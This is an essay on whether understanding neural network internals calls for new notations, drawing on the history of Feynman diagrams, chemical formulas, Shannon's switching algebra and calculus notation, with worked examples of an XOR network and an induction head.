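# Does understanding neural network internals require new formal notations?

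## What is a notation, and how are neural networks written down now?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a picture or text, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Programmers choose the form of the steps, but a training procedure sets the numbers in them, adjusting them little by little until the outputs come close to the desired ones. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are neural networks with billions of these numbers or more. Anyone with a copy of a network can print every number and repeat every step, but will usually learn very little from this about how the network arrives at its answers.

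Interpretability researchers try to explain how neural networks work internally. This matters to AI safety researchers because such an explanation might let them predict what a network will do in untested situations. Part of the difficulty may lie in the language used to describe networks. The blog post *Use of Notation*, written for machine-learning researchers, argues that new problems call for new notations and that a bad first choice can badly slow a line of research. The obvious comparison with Roman numerals, which many people blame for holding back arithmetic, is less simple than it looks.

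### Notation, operative notation, formalism

In *Mathematical Notations*, the philosopher Schlimm (2025) defines a notation as a set of systematically constructed expressions, where an expression is an arrangement of characters. The arrangement doesn't have to be a line of text. The raised position of the 3 in 2³ carries meaning, and drawings made of lines and arrows also count. Readers also need to know conventions that aren't visible on the page. A notation is therefore a system of marks with rules for combining and reading them.

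Some notations also have rules for turning expressions into other expressions. Schlimm calls such notations operative, and Roman numerals are one example. To add LII and XVIII, write all the characters together (LIIXVIII), sort them by value (LXVIIIII), then trade five Is for a V and two Vs for an X, which gives LXX. Adding 52 and 18 in modern numerals requires remembering that 2 and 8 make 10, and carrying the 1. Roman addition is therefore easier to learn, but it takes more writing, so which is better depends on who is adding and how often.

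A musical score is mostly not operative. It records what to play, and musicians do not normally derive one score from another by rule. Schlimm points out that Bach sometimes did, so a notation can be more or less operative. Diagrams vary in the same way. Geometers in Euclid's tradition add lines to a figure during a proof, whereas mathematicians often read the arrow diagrams of category theory (an abstract theory of how structures map to one another) without redrawing them. The difference matters because calculating with a notation lets people derive results they did not put into it.

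A formalism is a set of exact definitions and rules of inference, which people may write in more than one notation. For example, Gottlob Frege wrote classical propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", with branching lines. Charles Peirce wrote it with closed curves drawn around letters, and modern textbooks use rows of symbols. The same arguments are valid in all three notations.

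### Three things a new notation could be

People who ask for a new notation may only want new symbols for ideas they already have. For example, the nineteenth-century logician William Stanley Jevons preferred to write "not A" as *a* instead of A with a prime, partly because it took one fewer pen stroke. This saves effort for someone who writes many negations, but it does not change the logic.

They may, however, need new concepts. Schlimm argues that the novelty in the algebraic geometry of Vieta and Descartes was a mapping between geometry and algebra, rather than the revolution in notation that histories of mathematics sometimes describe. Both subjects already had notations. The equation y = mx + b directly describes a set of pairs of numbers. It describes a line only because a coordinate system assigns a point to each pair.

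Or they may want a new method of calculation. A printed telephone directory has the same marks and the same content whether a reader searches it page by page or opens it in the middle and keeps halving the part that must contain the name, but halving is much faster.

For neural networks, too, a new notation differs from a new concept or a new method of calculation. Redrawing a familiar matrix product as boxes and wires changes the notation. The word "feature" has no agreed formal definition, and settling what a feature of a network is would be a conceptual advance, whatever symbol people chose for it. A procedure that used a network's parameters to work out how it will treat a whole class of inputs, without running it, would be a new method of calculation.

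Notational and conceptual innovations are not always easy to separate. Jevons took the small *a* from Augustus De Morgan, who wrote *a* for the contrary of A and A for the contrary of *a*. In that system nobody can write "not not A" as something distinct from A, so the choice of notation prevents a logician from expressing doubt that the two are equivalent. Schlimm suspects that notational and conceptual innovations usually occur together, which makes it hard to credit either one alone.

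### The same information at a different price

A change of notation can make information easier to use without adding any. Larkin and Simon (1987), in the cognitive science paper *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, call two representations informationally equivalent if a reader can infer all the information in either one from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, every inference that is quick and easy from one is also quick and easy from the other. A table of coordinates and a graph of the same points are only informationally equivalent, because a peak or a sudden jump is much easier to spot in the graph.

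Larkin and Simon traced such differences mainly to search and recognition. A reader may have to search a whole list of sentences for the two or three facts that an inference needs, while a diagram often puts those facts next to each other. A diagram can also make explicit what a sentence only implies. For example, the sentence "a line crosses two parallel lines" doesn't mention the eight angles that the lines form, but a drawing shows all of them. The benefit depends on the reader, however. On this account, physics students who have never learned to draw inferences from diagrams will find diagrams largely useless.

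Waszek (2023), in *Informational equivalence but computational differences?*, turns that last point into a criticism, arguing that the approach never compares two representations in themselves, only each representation together with a particular way of using it. I think this is right to the extent that "notation X is better than notation Y" is incomplete until someone specifies for whom and for what task.

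A neural network's parameters and the rules for applying them already determine everything it computes, so no notation can add to that information. Rewriting them without losing information can only make some conclusions easier to draw. A description short enough to read will nearly always leave something out, and a description that does so can also be wrong.

### A network small enough to write out

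A neural network is made of units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a fixed number, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. The fixed numbers, including the biases, are the network's weights. The units' outputs, which change with the network's input, are its activations. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its input.

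The textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks*, by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, works through a network with two inputs and two hidden units, "hidden" meaning that they lie between input and output. Its task is "exclusive or": the output should be 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1, and otherwise 0. A weighted sum of the inputs cannot do this, and the best-fitting one gives 0.5 every time. The hidden units therefore apply the function max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with 0. As equations, the whole network is:

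```
h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 - 1)
y  = h1 - 2*h2
```

With both inputs at 1, h1 is 2, h2 is 1 and the output is 0, as it should be. Algebra also simplifies the equations. Both hidden units depend only on the sum s = x1 + x2, so y = max(0, s) - 2 max(0, s - 1). Between s = 0 and s = 1 the output rises as s, and above 1 it falls as 2 - s. The formula also covers inputs the network wasn't designed for. Inputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give 1, and inputs of 2 and 1 give -1.

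The same network as a matrix product, with the four possible inputs stacked as the rows of a matrix X, looks like this:

```
y = max(0, XW + c) w      W = | 1  1 |    c = ( 0  -1 )    w = |  1 |
                              | 1  1 |                         | -2 |
```

| X | XW | XW + c | max(0, XW + c) | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, -1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
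| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 0 |

Here a reader can follow all the inputs at once and see that the two middle rows, whose correct answer is 1, become identical at the first step. The formula on the left would also stay the same if each layer had ten thousand units, which is why research papers favour it.

In the drawing, every arrow that leaves an input has the weight 1:

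```
x1 ---------> h1 (bias  0) ---  1 ---+
    \     /                          |
      \ /                            |
       X                             +---> y
      / \                            |
    /     \                          |
x2 ---------> h2 (bias -1) --- -2 ---+
```

The diagram makes it easy to see that each input reaches the output twice, once through h1 with a positive weight and once through h2 with a negative one. The lecture slides *Multimedia I*, which apply Larkin and Simon's analysis to diagrams of this sort, observe that a reader can find everything that points to a given item by following lines. But the diagram leaves out the function max(0, z), so a reader who wanted to derive the tent shape would go back to the equations. *Deep Feedforward Networks* describes unit-by-unit drawings as explicit and unambiguous but too bulky for larger networks, and offers a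 version with one node per layer, which takes less space but doesn't show individual units.

Programmers can also write a network as code. Another textbook chapter, *Neural Networks*, gives a two-layer network as a sum, as matrix shorthand and as a short algorithm that loops over the hidden units.

Researchers can also study a network through interventions, in which they replace an internal value and observe how the output changes. Setting h2 to 0 while both inputs are 1 changes the output from 0 to 2. When only one input is 1, the same intervention has no effect because h2 is already 0. So h2 cancels the output when both inputs are 1. Real networks are seldom this simple. Training would usually not produce whole numbers, and a large network may represent more features than it has dimensions, so that the features overlap (superposition).

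### Attention and the induction head

Language models process text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the network holds a list of activations, and successive layers add to their values. The units described so far work on one position at a time, while attention heads move information between positions.

A head multiplies the activations at each position by three weight matrices, which yields three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update position t, it takes the query at t and the key at each position s up to and including t, multiplies them entry by entry and sums the products. This sum, the inner product of the two lists, is high where query and key match. The head then converts the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Apart from a constant that scales the scores, the formula is:

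```
share(t, s) = exp(q_t · k_s) / (sum over all r up to t of exp(q_t · k_r))
```

Finally, the head averages the values according to these shares, multiplies the average by one more weight matrix, and adds the result to the activations at t. When one position gets nearly the whole share, researchers say that the head attends to that position, and it roughly copies information from there to t.

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If a text contains A B and A appears again, the head raises the probability that B comes next. For example, A and B might be the first name and surname of a character invented for that text.

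One attention step would not normally be enough. A head could match the new A with the old A, but the activations at the old A hold no information about B, since B comes later and heads only draw on earlier positions. The network gets round this in two steps, in two different layers:

1. A head in an earlier layer attends from every position to the position just before it, and copies across a record of the token there. The activations at B's position now hold two facts: this token is B, and the previous token was A.
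2. The induction head, in a later layer, computes a query from the current token, A, and keys from the records of previous tokens. Query and key match at B's position. The head copies the identity of the token there, B, into the prediction.

The behaviour is a fair test case for a notation because it can be described in one sentence, while its mechanism spans two layers and many weights. The equations for attention describe the mechanism exactly, but they don't contain the words "previous" and "match", which are a human interpretation of what particular weight matrices do.

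### Five tests

In a MathOverflow answer, the mathematician Terence Tao listed criteria for a good notation, which the software design blog Modeling Languages restates for its own field. Every well-formed expression should have exactly one meaning, and every object in the domain should have at least one expression. Natural concepts should be easy to express and unnatural ones hard. Writing mistakes should be easy to catch. Similar things should look similar, the rules for manipulating expressions should resemble rules users already know, and natural operations on the objects should correspond to natural operations on the symbols. Tao also distinguishes the one-time effort of learning a notation from the recurring effort of using it.

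Even in mathematics, these criteria do not single out one best notation. Deyan Ginev, recommending the answer on a mailing list in 2020, remarked that it lists fifteen notations for the inner product, the operation an attention head uses to score a position. Network weights do not meet the criterion that unnatural things should be hard to express, because a matrix of random numbers is as easy to write down as one that implements an induction head.

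Tao had mathematics in mind, and a trained network is a particular object about which people can be mistaken. Adapted to that situation, the criteria suggest five tests for any candidate:

1. Its expressions have one meaning. Two researchers who read the same expression should take it to describe the same thing in the network. This is Tao's first criterion unchanged.
2. One can calculate with it. From a description of the two attention steps, a reader should be able to derive by rule that the model continues A B … A with B. Tao's criterion about operations and Schlimm's notion of an operative notation both point here.
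3. Someone can show its statements false of a network. If the description of the induction head is correct, then replacing the record "the previous token was A" at B's position with a record of some other token should weaken the prediction of B. If it does not, the description is wrong. Nothing in Tao's list corresponds to this.
4. It stays readable as networks grow. The drawing of six arrows above is pleasant to read, and a drawing of six billion would not be. This is a matter of Tao's recurring costs.
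5. People other than its inventors gain by using it. Tao's one-time costs come in at this point, since newcomers have to pay them and inventors already have.

The last of these is the hardest to apply fairly. John Venn called Frege's logical notation "cumbrous and inconvenient" while admitting that he had not learned it well enough to solve problems with it. Schlimm treats this as a standing difficulty in judging notations, because a familiar notation feels natural whatever its merits. Inventors, in turn, are biased toward their own notations. In 1924 the historian Florian Cajori blamed the failure of three international attempts to unify mathematical notation on each participant's wish for a perfect notation, "which was, of course, the one he himself proposed". An inventor's report that a new notation makes networks easier to understand is therefore weak evidence. The evidence would be stronger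 if outsiders, after a reasonable time learning the notation, used it to find something they had missed with equations and code.

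## How did new notations help earlier sciences?

Physicists use Feynman diagrams to organise calculations in quantum physics, chemists use formulas to record the composition of substances, and electrical engineers use Boolean algebra to describe circuits of switches. People other than the inventors have used each notation for decades. In each case, we can say fairly exactly what the notation let people do that was impossible or very difficult without it.

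### Feynman diagrams

Quantum electrodynamics (QED) is the theory of how light interacts with electrically charged particles such as electrons. In QED, two electrons repel each other by exchanging photons, the particles of light. They can exchange any number of photons in many ways. To find the probability that the electrons will scatter, a physicist has to add up a mathematical term for each way.

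By the 1930s physicists knew how to set up such calculations but rarely got past the simplest term. The historian Kaiser (2005) explains in *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams* that many of the further terms came out infinite, and that there were too many terms to keep track of. When one of Werner Heisenberg's graduate students attempted just the first round of corrections, he got hundreds of terms, and single contributions ran to four or five lines of algebra. It was easy to mix terms up or leave one out.

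In 1948 Richard Feynman proposed making a drawing for each term. The simplest drawing for two electrons, with time running upwards, looks like this:

```
x3              x4
  \            /
   \          /
    x5 ~~~~~ x6
   /          \
  /            \
x1              x2
```

One electron travels from x1 to x5 and on to x3, the other from x2 to x6 and on to x4, and a photon passes between x5 and x6. Each mark in the drawing stands for a factor in a formula:

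| Mark | Factor |
|---|---|
| straight line from x1 to x5 | K(5,1), the amplitude for an electron to get from x1 to x5 |
| wavy line between x5 and x6 | δ(s²), the amplitude for a photon to cross the distance s between them |
| vertex, where a wavy line meets an electron's path | eγ, the electron's charge times a set of matrices that keep track of its spin |

An amplitude is a quantity that physicists square to get a probability. They multiply all the factors together and then integrate over x5 and x6, because the exchange could happen at any place and time. Apart from a constant, the result is:

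```
e² ∫∫ [K(3,5) γ K(5,1)] [K(4,6) γ K(6,2)] δ(s²) dx5 dx6
```

A reader can check the formula against the drawing. The formula has four Ks for the four straight lines, one δ for the wavy line, and e² for the two vertices.

Adding a photon to a drawing adds two vertices and therefore another factor of e², which is about 1/137 in the units physicists use. Terms with two photons are roughly 137 times smaller than the term with one, and terms with three are roughly 19,000 times smaller, so physicists can leave out drawings with more than a few photons and still get an accurate answer.

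The number of drawings grows quickly, however. With two photons there are already nine:

| What happens | Drawings |
|---|---|
| Both photons pass between the electrons, either in order or crossing over | 2 |
| One photon passes between them, and one electron emits the other photon before the exchange and reabsorbs it afterwards | 2 |
| One photon passes between them, and one electron emits and reabsorbs the other photon entirely before or entirely after the exchange | 4 |
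| The exchanged photon turns into an electron and its antiparticle, which turn back into a photon | 1 |

Physicists can check that no term in a calculation is missing by drawing the Feynman diagrams. They can then translate the diagrams into integrals one at a time and deal with the infinities in each integral separately.

*Feynman's Struggle and Dyson's Surprise* (Wüthrich, 2013) reconstructs the origin of Feynman's diagrams from unpublished manuscripts. In 1947 Feynman was trying to picture the motion that the standard equation for the electron implies, not to find a bookkeeping device. His early drawings show an electron zigzagging across a grid at the speed of light, and he solved the equation by counting the possible zigzags. This worked for one electron, but he could not fit in the interaction between two ("this stinks", the notes read). He got past the problem by treating an electron's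 whole passage from one point to another as a single step. The straight lines in a Feynman diagram are useful partly because they leave out the zigzags.

Wüthrich adds that a Feynman diagram combines terms that physicists using older methods often had to treat separately. The wavy line above, for example, covers both the case where the right-hand electron emits the photon and the case where the left-hand one does.

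### How other physicists learned the diagrams

Feynman first presented the diagrams in the spring of 1948, to a meeting of 28 theorists in Pennsylvania. He spoke late in the day, after a long lecture by Julian Schwinger, who had found a way to remove the infinities without diagrams. Niels Bohr, Paul Dirac and Edward Teller kept interrupting to ask how the drawings fitted the principles of quantum physics, and others asked what the rules for using them were. Kaiser reports that even Hans Bethe, Feynman's senior colleague and an authority on QED, needed repeated coaching afterwards. Wüthrich thinks the main problem was the outdated theory on which Feynman had based the method, rather than the drawings, but the questions at the meeting are consistent with either explanation.

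Freeman Dyson, who had spent much of that year talking with Feynman and Schwinger, supplied the missing rules. In two papers published in 1949, before Feynman's own, he explained step by step how to draw the diagrams and translate them into integrals, and derived these instructions from the accepted theory. He also proved that the methods of Feynman, Schwinger and the Japanese physicist Sin-Itiro Tomonaga were mathematically equivalent, so physicists could in principle make the same predictions without the diagrams. In Larkin and Simon's terms, the methods were informationally equivalent but far from computationally equivalent.

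The diagrams did make a new kind of argument practical. Until then, physicists had removed the infinities only from the first round of corrections, and only in a few problems. Dyson used the shapes of the diagrams to trace the infinities to two basic kinds of process that recur inside larger ones. He then absorbed these processes into corrected versions of the lines and vertices, so physicists only had to consider diagrams without them. The infinite factors appeared only in combinations that physicists could replace with the electron's measured mass and charge. Because the argument depended on how lines connect rather than on the details of particular integrals, it applied to diagrams of any size.

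How much credit Feynman diagrams deserve is debatable. Smeenk's *Tools without Theories*, a review of Kaiser's book on the diagrams, notes that Dyson regarded them as an easy way to generate terms that were already in the mathematics. Feynman disagreed, and many later physicists argued that the diagrams come before the mathematics.

Published rules were not enough to spread Feynman diagrams. Dyson taught the method in person to a group of young researchers at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, who then took jobs elsewhere and taught their own students. Kaiser found that this group and the people they trained wrote more than four-fifths of the articles that used the diagrams in the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, between 1949 and 1954. Most of the 114 authors had learned from Dyson or one of his pupils, and all but two of the others had dealt with Feynman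 directly. More than 80 percent were still in training when they started using the diagrams. One of Dyson's pupils advised a graduate student at the University of Pennsylvania, where nobody from the Princeton group worked, to change topic or leave graduate school.

Even people who used the diagrams did not always agree on how to read them. In the winter of 1950, a student and two postdoctoral researchers exchanged long letters about why they kept getting different answers to what should have been the same calculation. The diagrams might well have failed if someone had tested them that year on physicists who had only read about them. So if outsiders struggle with a notation at first, that is weak evidence against it, at least until they have been taught it properly.

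Most of these articles did not use the diagrams for the purpose Feynman and Dyson had in mind. Fewer than 20 percent contained long QED calculations, and more than half were about nuclear particles. The force between nuclear particles is much stronger, and experiments put the number corresponding to 1/137 somewhere between 7 and 57. Each additional exchange then makes a term larger, so a physicist cannot stop after a few rounds. Feynman warned Enrico Fermi in 1951: "Don't believe any calculation in meson theory which uses a Feynman diagram!" (Mesons are particles involved in nuclear forces.)

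Theorists kept drawing the diagrams anyway. Some used them to keep track of which particles took part in which collisions, and others to judge which of two effects was likely to be stronger. These uses were reasonable, but the diagrams were then closer to labels than to an operative notation. Physicists did not find a rule-bound way to make such step-by-step calculations for the strong nuclear force until 1973. A notation can thus look the same and remain popular in a field where the rules that made it reliable no longer hold.

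### An error that lasted eight years

Robert Karplus and Norman Kroll, two researchers Dyson taught at Princeton, used the diagrams to calculate the electron's magnetic moment, which measures how strongly a magnetic field acts on the electron. Without corrections, its value is 1 in suitable units. Schwinger had calculated the first correction, which takes one diagram. Karplus and Kroll calculated the second, which takes seven, and arrived at a value of 1.001147. This agreed very well with the measurements of the time, and Kaiser cites it as an example of what the diagrams made possible.

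The result was wrong, however. Styer (2012), in *Calculation of the anomalous magnetic moment of the electron*, traces how physicists corrected it. The theory gives the moment as a series:

```
moment = 1 + (1/2)(α/π) + C (α/π)² + ...
```

Here α is the number 1/137 from before, so α/π is about 0.0023. Karplus and Kroll found that C was -2.973. Eight years later André Petermann, in the two-page paper *Fourth order magnetic moment of the electron* (1957), and independently Charles Sommerfield found that it was -0.328. With today's value of α, the first two corrections give:

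| Calculation | C | Moment |
|---|---|---|
| Schwinger's term alone | none | 1.0011614 |
| Karplus and Kroll | -2.973 | 1.0011454 |
| Petermann; Sommerfield | -0.328 | 1.0011596 |
| Modern measurement | | 1.0011597 |

Karplus and Kroll published a figure of 1.001147, which is about seven times further from the modern measurement than Schwinger's term alone. Kroll later said that the mistakes were arithmetical and that they had made "some internal checks but not nearly enough". They knew from the diagrams which integrals to evaluate, but the evaluation was still long and error-prone. Their result also agreed with early measurements, so that comparison did not reveal the problem.

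Physicists have since extended the series to (α/π)⁵. The five rounds of corrections require 1, 7, 72, 891 and 12,672 diagrams. The notation has also helped physicists find errors in calculations this large. Two independent calculations of about half of the 12,672 diagrams disagreed by about five standard deviations, far too much for chance. Aoyama, Hayakawa and colleagues therefore compared the two piece by piece in *Verification of the tenth-Order QED contribution to the anomalous magnetic moment* (2024).

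They first combined the diagrams into 389 groups and named each group with a string of letters. Each letter stands for a photon, and the name lists the letter of the photon that starts or ends at each vertex, from left to right along the electron's path. With two photons, the names are abab and abba. The string aabb is excluded because cutting the electron line in the middle would split the diagram in two. With five photons, a typical name is abbcddeeca.

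The two calculations had organised their integrals differently, so Aoyama and colleagues also had to derive how far apart the two results should be for each group. No single group deviated suspiciously, but in 98 groups the small deviations tended to go the same way, and together they accounted for the disagreement. The names of these groups all contain one doubled letter, which represents a photon that the electron emits and immediately reabsorbs. When the researchers recalculated the 98 integrals more precisely, 85 of them came out lower. The total fell from 7.604 to 6.800, close to the rival result of 6.828. Without a common way to divide the problem into parts, the two sides would have had little to compare except their totals.

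*Measurement of the Electron Magnetic Moment* (2022) reports a value of 1.00115965218059, and the theoretical prediction in *Lepton Magnetic Moments* (2026) matches it to twelve decimal places. The remaining difference is 2.3 standard deviations.

### Chemical formulas

In the early nineteenth century, the chemist John Dalton drew atoms as circles with different markings. His Swedish contemporary Jöns Jacob Berzelius wrote them as letters, with numbers to show how many of each a compound contains. *How Notations Evolve* (Zhang, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2026), a comparative history of notations, describes Berzelius's notation as an attempt to apply algebra to chemistry. In both subjects, the order of terms around a plus sign does not matter and parentheses group things, but the multiplication sign had no clear meaning in chemistry.

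Alcohol and ether show what chemists gain from the letters. By weight, alcohol is 52.1% carbon, 13.1% hydrogen and 34.7% oxygen, while ether is 64.8% carbon, 13.6% hydrogen and 21.6% oxygen. It is hard to see from these percentages how one could turn into the other. In modern formulas, alcohol is C₂H₆O and ether is C₄H₁₀O. Ether has four carbon atoms and alcohol has two, so making one unit of ether takes at least two units of alcohol:

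```
2 C₂H₆O  =  C₄H₁₂O₂  =  C₄H₁₀O + H₂O
```

The atoms left over are those of one unit of water. A chemist who knows only that alcohol has turned into ether can therefore predict that water also forms, and how much. This works because chemical reactions neither create nor destroy atoms, so each letter must occur equally often on both sides. Chemists balance a reaction by finding whole numbers that make this true. The historian Ursula Klein, on whose work Zhang and colleagues draw, calls Berzelius's formulas "paper tools" because chemists could work on a problem by manipulating them, much as they did with laboratory equipment.

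Chemists can also rearrange a formula to propose how a substance is organised. They can write copper sulphate as CuSO₄ or as CuO + SO₃. Both formulas show one copper atom, one sulphur atom and four oxygen atoms, but the second suggests that the substance consists of two parts, copper oxide and an oxide of sulphur. Berzelius came to distinguish "empirical" formulas, which follow directly from a correct chemical analysis, from "rational" formulas, which express an idea about the substance and may vary with the chemist's point of view. It was often unclear which rational formula was true.

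The arithmetic cannot settle such questions or show whether a reaction that balances on paper will happen in a flask. Because the formulas give only the number of each kind of atom, two substances can have the same formula. For example, C₂H₆O is the formula of both ordinary alcohol, a liquid, and dimethyl ether, a gas. Chemists needed structural formulas, which show how the atoms are joined, to tell such substances apart. After the discovery of the electron, Gilbert Lewis added dots to represent electrons.

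A list of a network's weights is like what Berzelius called an empirical formula, and a description of what an attention head does is like what he called a rational formula.

### Switching circuits

In the 1930s engineers built telephone exchanges and control systems out of relays, switches that an electric current opens or closes. Circuits with many relays were hard to design and harder to simplify. Claude Shannon's 1937 master's thesis, *A Symbolic Analysis of Relay and Switching Circuits*, showed that engineers could design and simplify them with an algebra that George Boole had published in the mid-nineteenth century for logical reasoning.

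Let x be 1 when a contact is closed, so that current can pass, and 0 when it is open. Two contacts in series, one after the other, let current through only if both are closed, which is written xy. Two contacts in parallel let current through if at least one is closed, written x + y. Finally, x' is a contact that is open whenever x is closed and closed whenever x is open. (Shannon actually used 1 for an open circuit and + for contacts in series. The algebra works just as well that way round.)

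Now take a circuit with two branches, one containing x and y and the other containing x and y':

```
        +---[x]---[y]----+
  ------+                +------      xy + xy'
        +---[x]---[y']---+

  ----------[x]-----------------      x
```

The algebra reduces the upper circuit to the lower one in three steps:

```
xy + xy' = x(y + y')     both branches contain x
         = x · 1         y or y' is always closed
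         = x             a connection that is always closed changes nothing
```

The simplified circuit has one contact instead of four and behaves the same way. An engineer could have found this out by trying all four settings of x and y. But twenty switches have more than a million settings, while the rules of the algebra hold for any number of switches. Engineers can also start by writing down the behaviour they want, then derive a circuit from it. Shannon's thesis does this for an electric combination lock and a machine that adds binary numbers.

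Shannon used an existing notation, Boole's algebra, to describe circuits. That algebra was itself partly borrowed, since, as Zhang and colleagues recount, it grew out of an attempt to treat sets as if they obeyed the laws of arithmetic. Shannon added a rule connecting its expressions to circuits, much as a coordinate system connects equations to lines. Engineers could then use theorems that logicians had already proved.

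This worked so well because a relay contact is either open or closed. Most neural networks also compute with values in between. In Boole's algebra, "exclusive or" is xy' + x'y. This formula matches the small "exclusive or" network when the inputs are 0 or 1, but it is undefined for inputs of 0.5 and 0.5, where the network still produces an output. Even for relays, the algebra leaves out the time a relay takes to move, so two circuits that are equal on paper can briefly behave differently while their switches are changing.

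### Do notations develop in a common way?

Zhang and colleagues surveyed many more cases. Their nineteen entries include sheet music, Feynman diagrams, chemical formulas, the programming language Python and several dance notations. They found 33 recurring patterns and sorted them into three social stages.

The first stage is invention and incubation, in which inventors usually adapt notations they already know, as Berzelius did with algebra. In the second, dispersion and divergence, other people take up the notation and change it. Feynman diagrams went through this stage in the 1950s, when, by Kaiser's account, students at Cornell came to draw them in a shared style that differed from those of students at Columbia or Chicago. In the third, institutionalisation and sanctification, textbooks, committees and software fix the notation, and it becomes hard to change. Users of SignWriting, a notation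 for sign languages, decided in 1984 to write signs from the signer's point of view instead of the observer's. The change took more than four years because ten years' worth of textbooks and documents used the old convention.

Zhang and colleagues also distinguish three functions of notation. A notation is descriptive when people use it to record things, as an empirical chemical formula does. It becomes generative when they use it to come up with new ideas, such as an untried reaction. It becomes evaluative when they judge things by how well the notation can represent them. For example, staff notation records pitch much better than timbre, and some music scholars have come to treat timbre as less important. Something similar could happen in interpretability if researchers concentrated on the parts of a network that their diagrams could show.

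The reliability of these patterns depends on how the researchers chose their cases. They started with music, dance, chemistry, physics and programming, where historians had already done detailed work, then added others, including juggling, until new cases yielded few new patterns. They concentrated on notations with a well-established character and purpose. The survey names Shannon as an inventor of juggling notation but does not cover relay circuits.

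This method can show that successful notations often have similar histories and suggest why, but it cannot show how often new notations succeed, because historians seldom study those that nobody adopted. The survey mentions some unsuccessful notations, such as the diagrams that Zirô Koba and Gyô Takeda developed in Japan at about the same time as Feynman and for the same purpose, but mainly as rivals of successful ones. The same researchers also chose the cases, identified the patterns and decided when to stop. They call the result an initial step and describe the three social stages as a spectrum.

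Notations also do not seem to spread on merit alone. According to Zhang and colleagues, Feynman's diagrams prevailed over Koba and Takeda's partly because of Feynman's fame and Princeton's influence. In mathematics, the sign = competed for a long time with a symbol that Descartes used, and Cajori credited the eventual adoption of = largely to the prestige of Leibniz, who preferred it. A notation's popularity is therefore only limited evidence that it works better than its rivals.

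## Did the notation cause the progress?

Calculus is an unusually good case for separating the effect of a notation from the effect of the ideas that arrive with it, because mathematicians in Britain and on the Continent used different notations for more than a century. Cell biology is also useful, because a biologist argued in 2002 that the field was stuck because it lacked a proper notation, and a standard one appeared seven years later.

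### Leibniz's notation and the chain rule

Calculus deals with rates of change. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz wrote dx for a tiny change in x and dy for the resulting change in y, so dy/dx is the rate at which y changes as x does. Suppose that y = u³, and that u in turn depends on x, with u = x² + 1. To find how fast y changes with x, multiply the two rates:

```
dy/dx = dy/du · du/dx = 3u² · 2x = 6x(x² + 1)²
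```

The chain rule can be written dy/dx = (dy/du)(du/dx). The two du's seem to cancel, as they would in ordinary fractions, so a student can guess the rule without seeing a proof. Modern textbooks usually define dy/dx as a limit rather than a fraction, but the guess is still correct.

People who treat dx and dy as separate quantities hardly need the chain rule. They write dy = 3u² du and du = 2x dx, then substitute. CMS Notes' *Teaching Calculus Through History's Lens* (2023) points out that neither Newton nor Leibniz had a separate chain rule, and that the term does not seem to appear in textbooks until the late nineteenth or early twentieth century. Students now need the rule largely because they learn Joseph-Louis Lagrange's later notation, in which the derivative of g(f(x)) is g'(f(x))f'(x).

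Leibniz's version is easier to remember partly because it omits the point at which each derivative is evaluated. A course page from Lancaster University, *Leibniz's notation for chain rule*, warns students to use the right points. When x is 1, u is 2, so the answer is 3 · 2² · 2 = 24. A student who puts 1 into both factors gets 6. Lagrange's g'(f(x)) is clumsier, but it shows that g' is evaluated at f(x).

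With more than two variables, cancelling can give a wrong answer. In suitable units, the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas obey PV = T. The symbol ∂ marks a rate of change that holds the other variable fixed:

```
∂P/∂V · ∂V/∂T · ∂T/∂P = (-T/V²) · (1/P) · V = -1
```

Cancelling would give 1, but it fails because each factor holds a different quantity fixed, and the symbols don't record which. This may help explain why Cajori, whom Schlimm quotes, counted thirty-five varieties of notation for such derivatives.

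### Did Newton's dots hold Britain back?

Isaac Newton thought of quantities as flowing in time, and wrote a dot over a letter for its rate of flow. In the example above, ẏ = 3u²u̇ and u̇ = 2xẋ, so ẏ = 6x(x² + 1)²ẋ. The substitution works as well as it does with d's. The chain rule, the usual example of the strength of Leibniz's notation, therefore shows an advantage over Lagrange's notation but not over Newton's.

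Schlimm points out that dx/dt names the variable with respect to which x changes, while a dot over x leaves that variable implicit. This matters little if everything depends on time alone, but it matters more for something like the height of a vibrating string, which depends on both time and position along the string.

The blog post *notation and thinking* (2010) repeats a popular story that British mathematicians lagged behind the rest of Europe for decades because they kept Newton's poorer dot notation. Charles Babbage, the designer of early computing machines, called the period the "Dot-age".

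The dates do not fit this story well. Guicciardini (1989), in the conclusion to *The Development of Newtonian Calculus in Britain, 1700–1800*, finds that Roger Cotes, Brook Taylor, James Stirling and Colin Maclaurin used Newton's calculus to make important original contributions in the first four decades of the eighteenth century. Britain began to lose ground only in the 1740s. By the middle of the century, only Thomas Simpson and John Landen were still achieving new results.

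Guicciardini found that, until about 1740, British and Continental mathematicians easily read each other's work and translated dots into d's. The historian Jeremy Gray endorses this finding in a review for the Mathematical Association of America, but adds that Leibniz's integral sign did give the Continent a distinct advantage.

Much of the evidence for a long decline comes from people who wanted reform. In *La época del punto*, Guicciardini (2007) traces the story to early nineteenth-century writers, including Babbage's circle at Cambridge, who wanted to bring Lagrange's algebraic methods to Britain and so had an obvious reason to paint the past as bleak. The historian Judith Grabiner found that Maclaurin's *Treatise of Fluxions* (1742) influenced mathematicians in France, and that its second half defends symbolic notation and calculates with it. Cajori had compared Maclaurin to a poet whom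 everyone praised and nobody read, and other historians dismissed the book as old-fashioned geometry.

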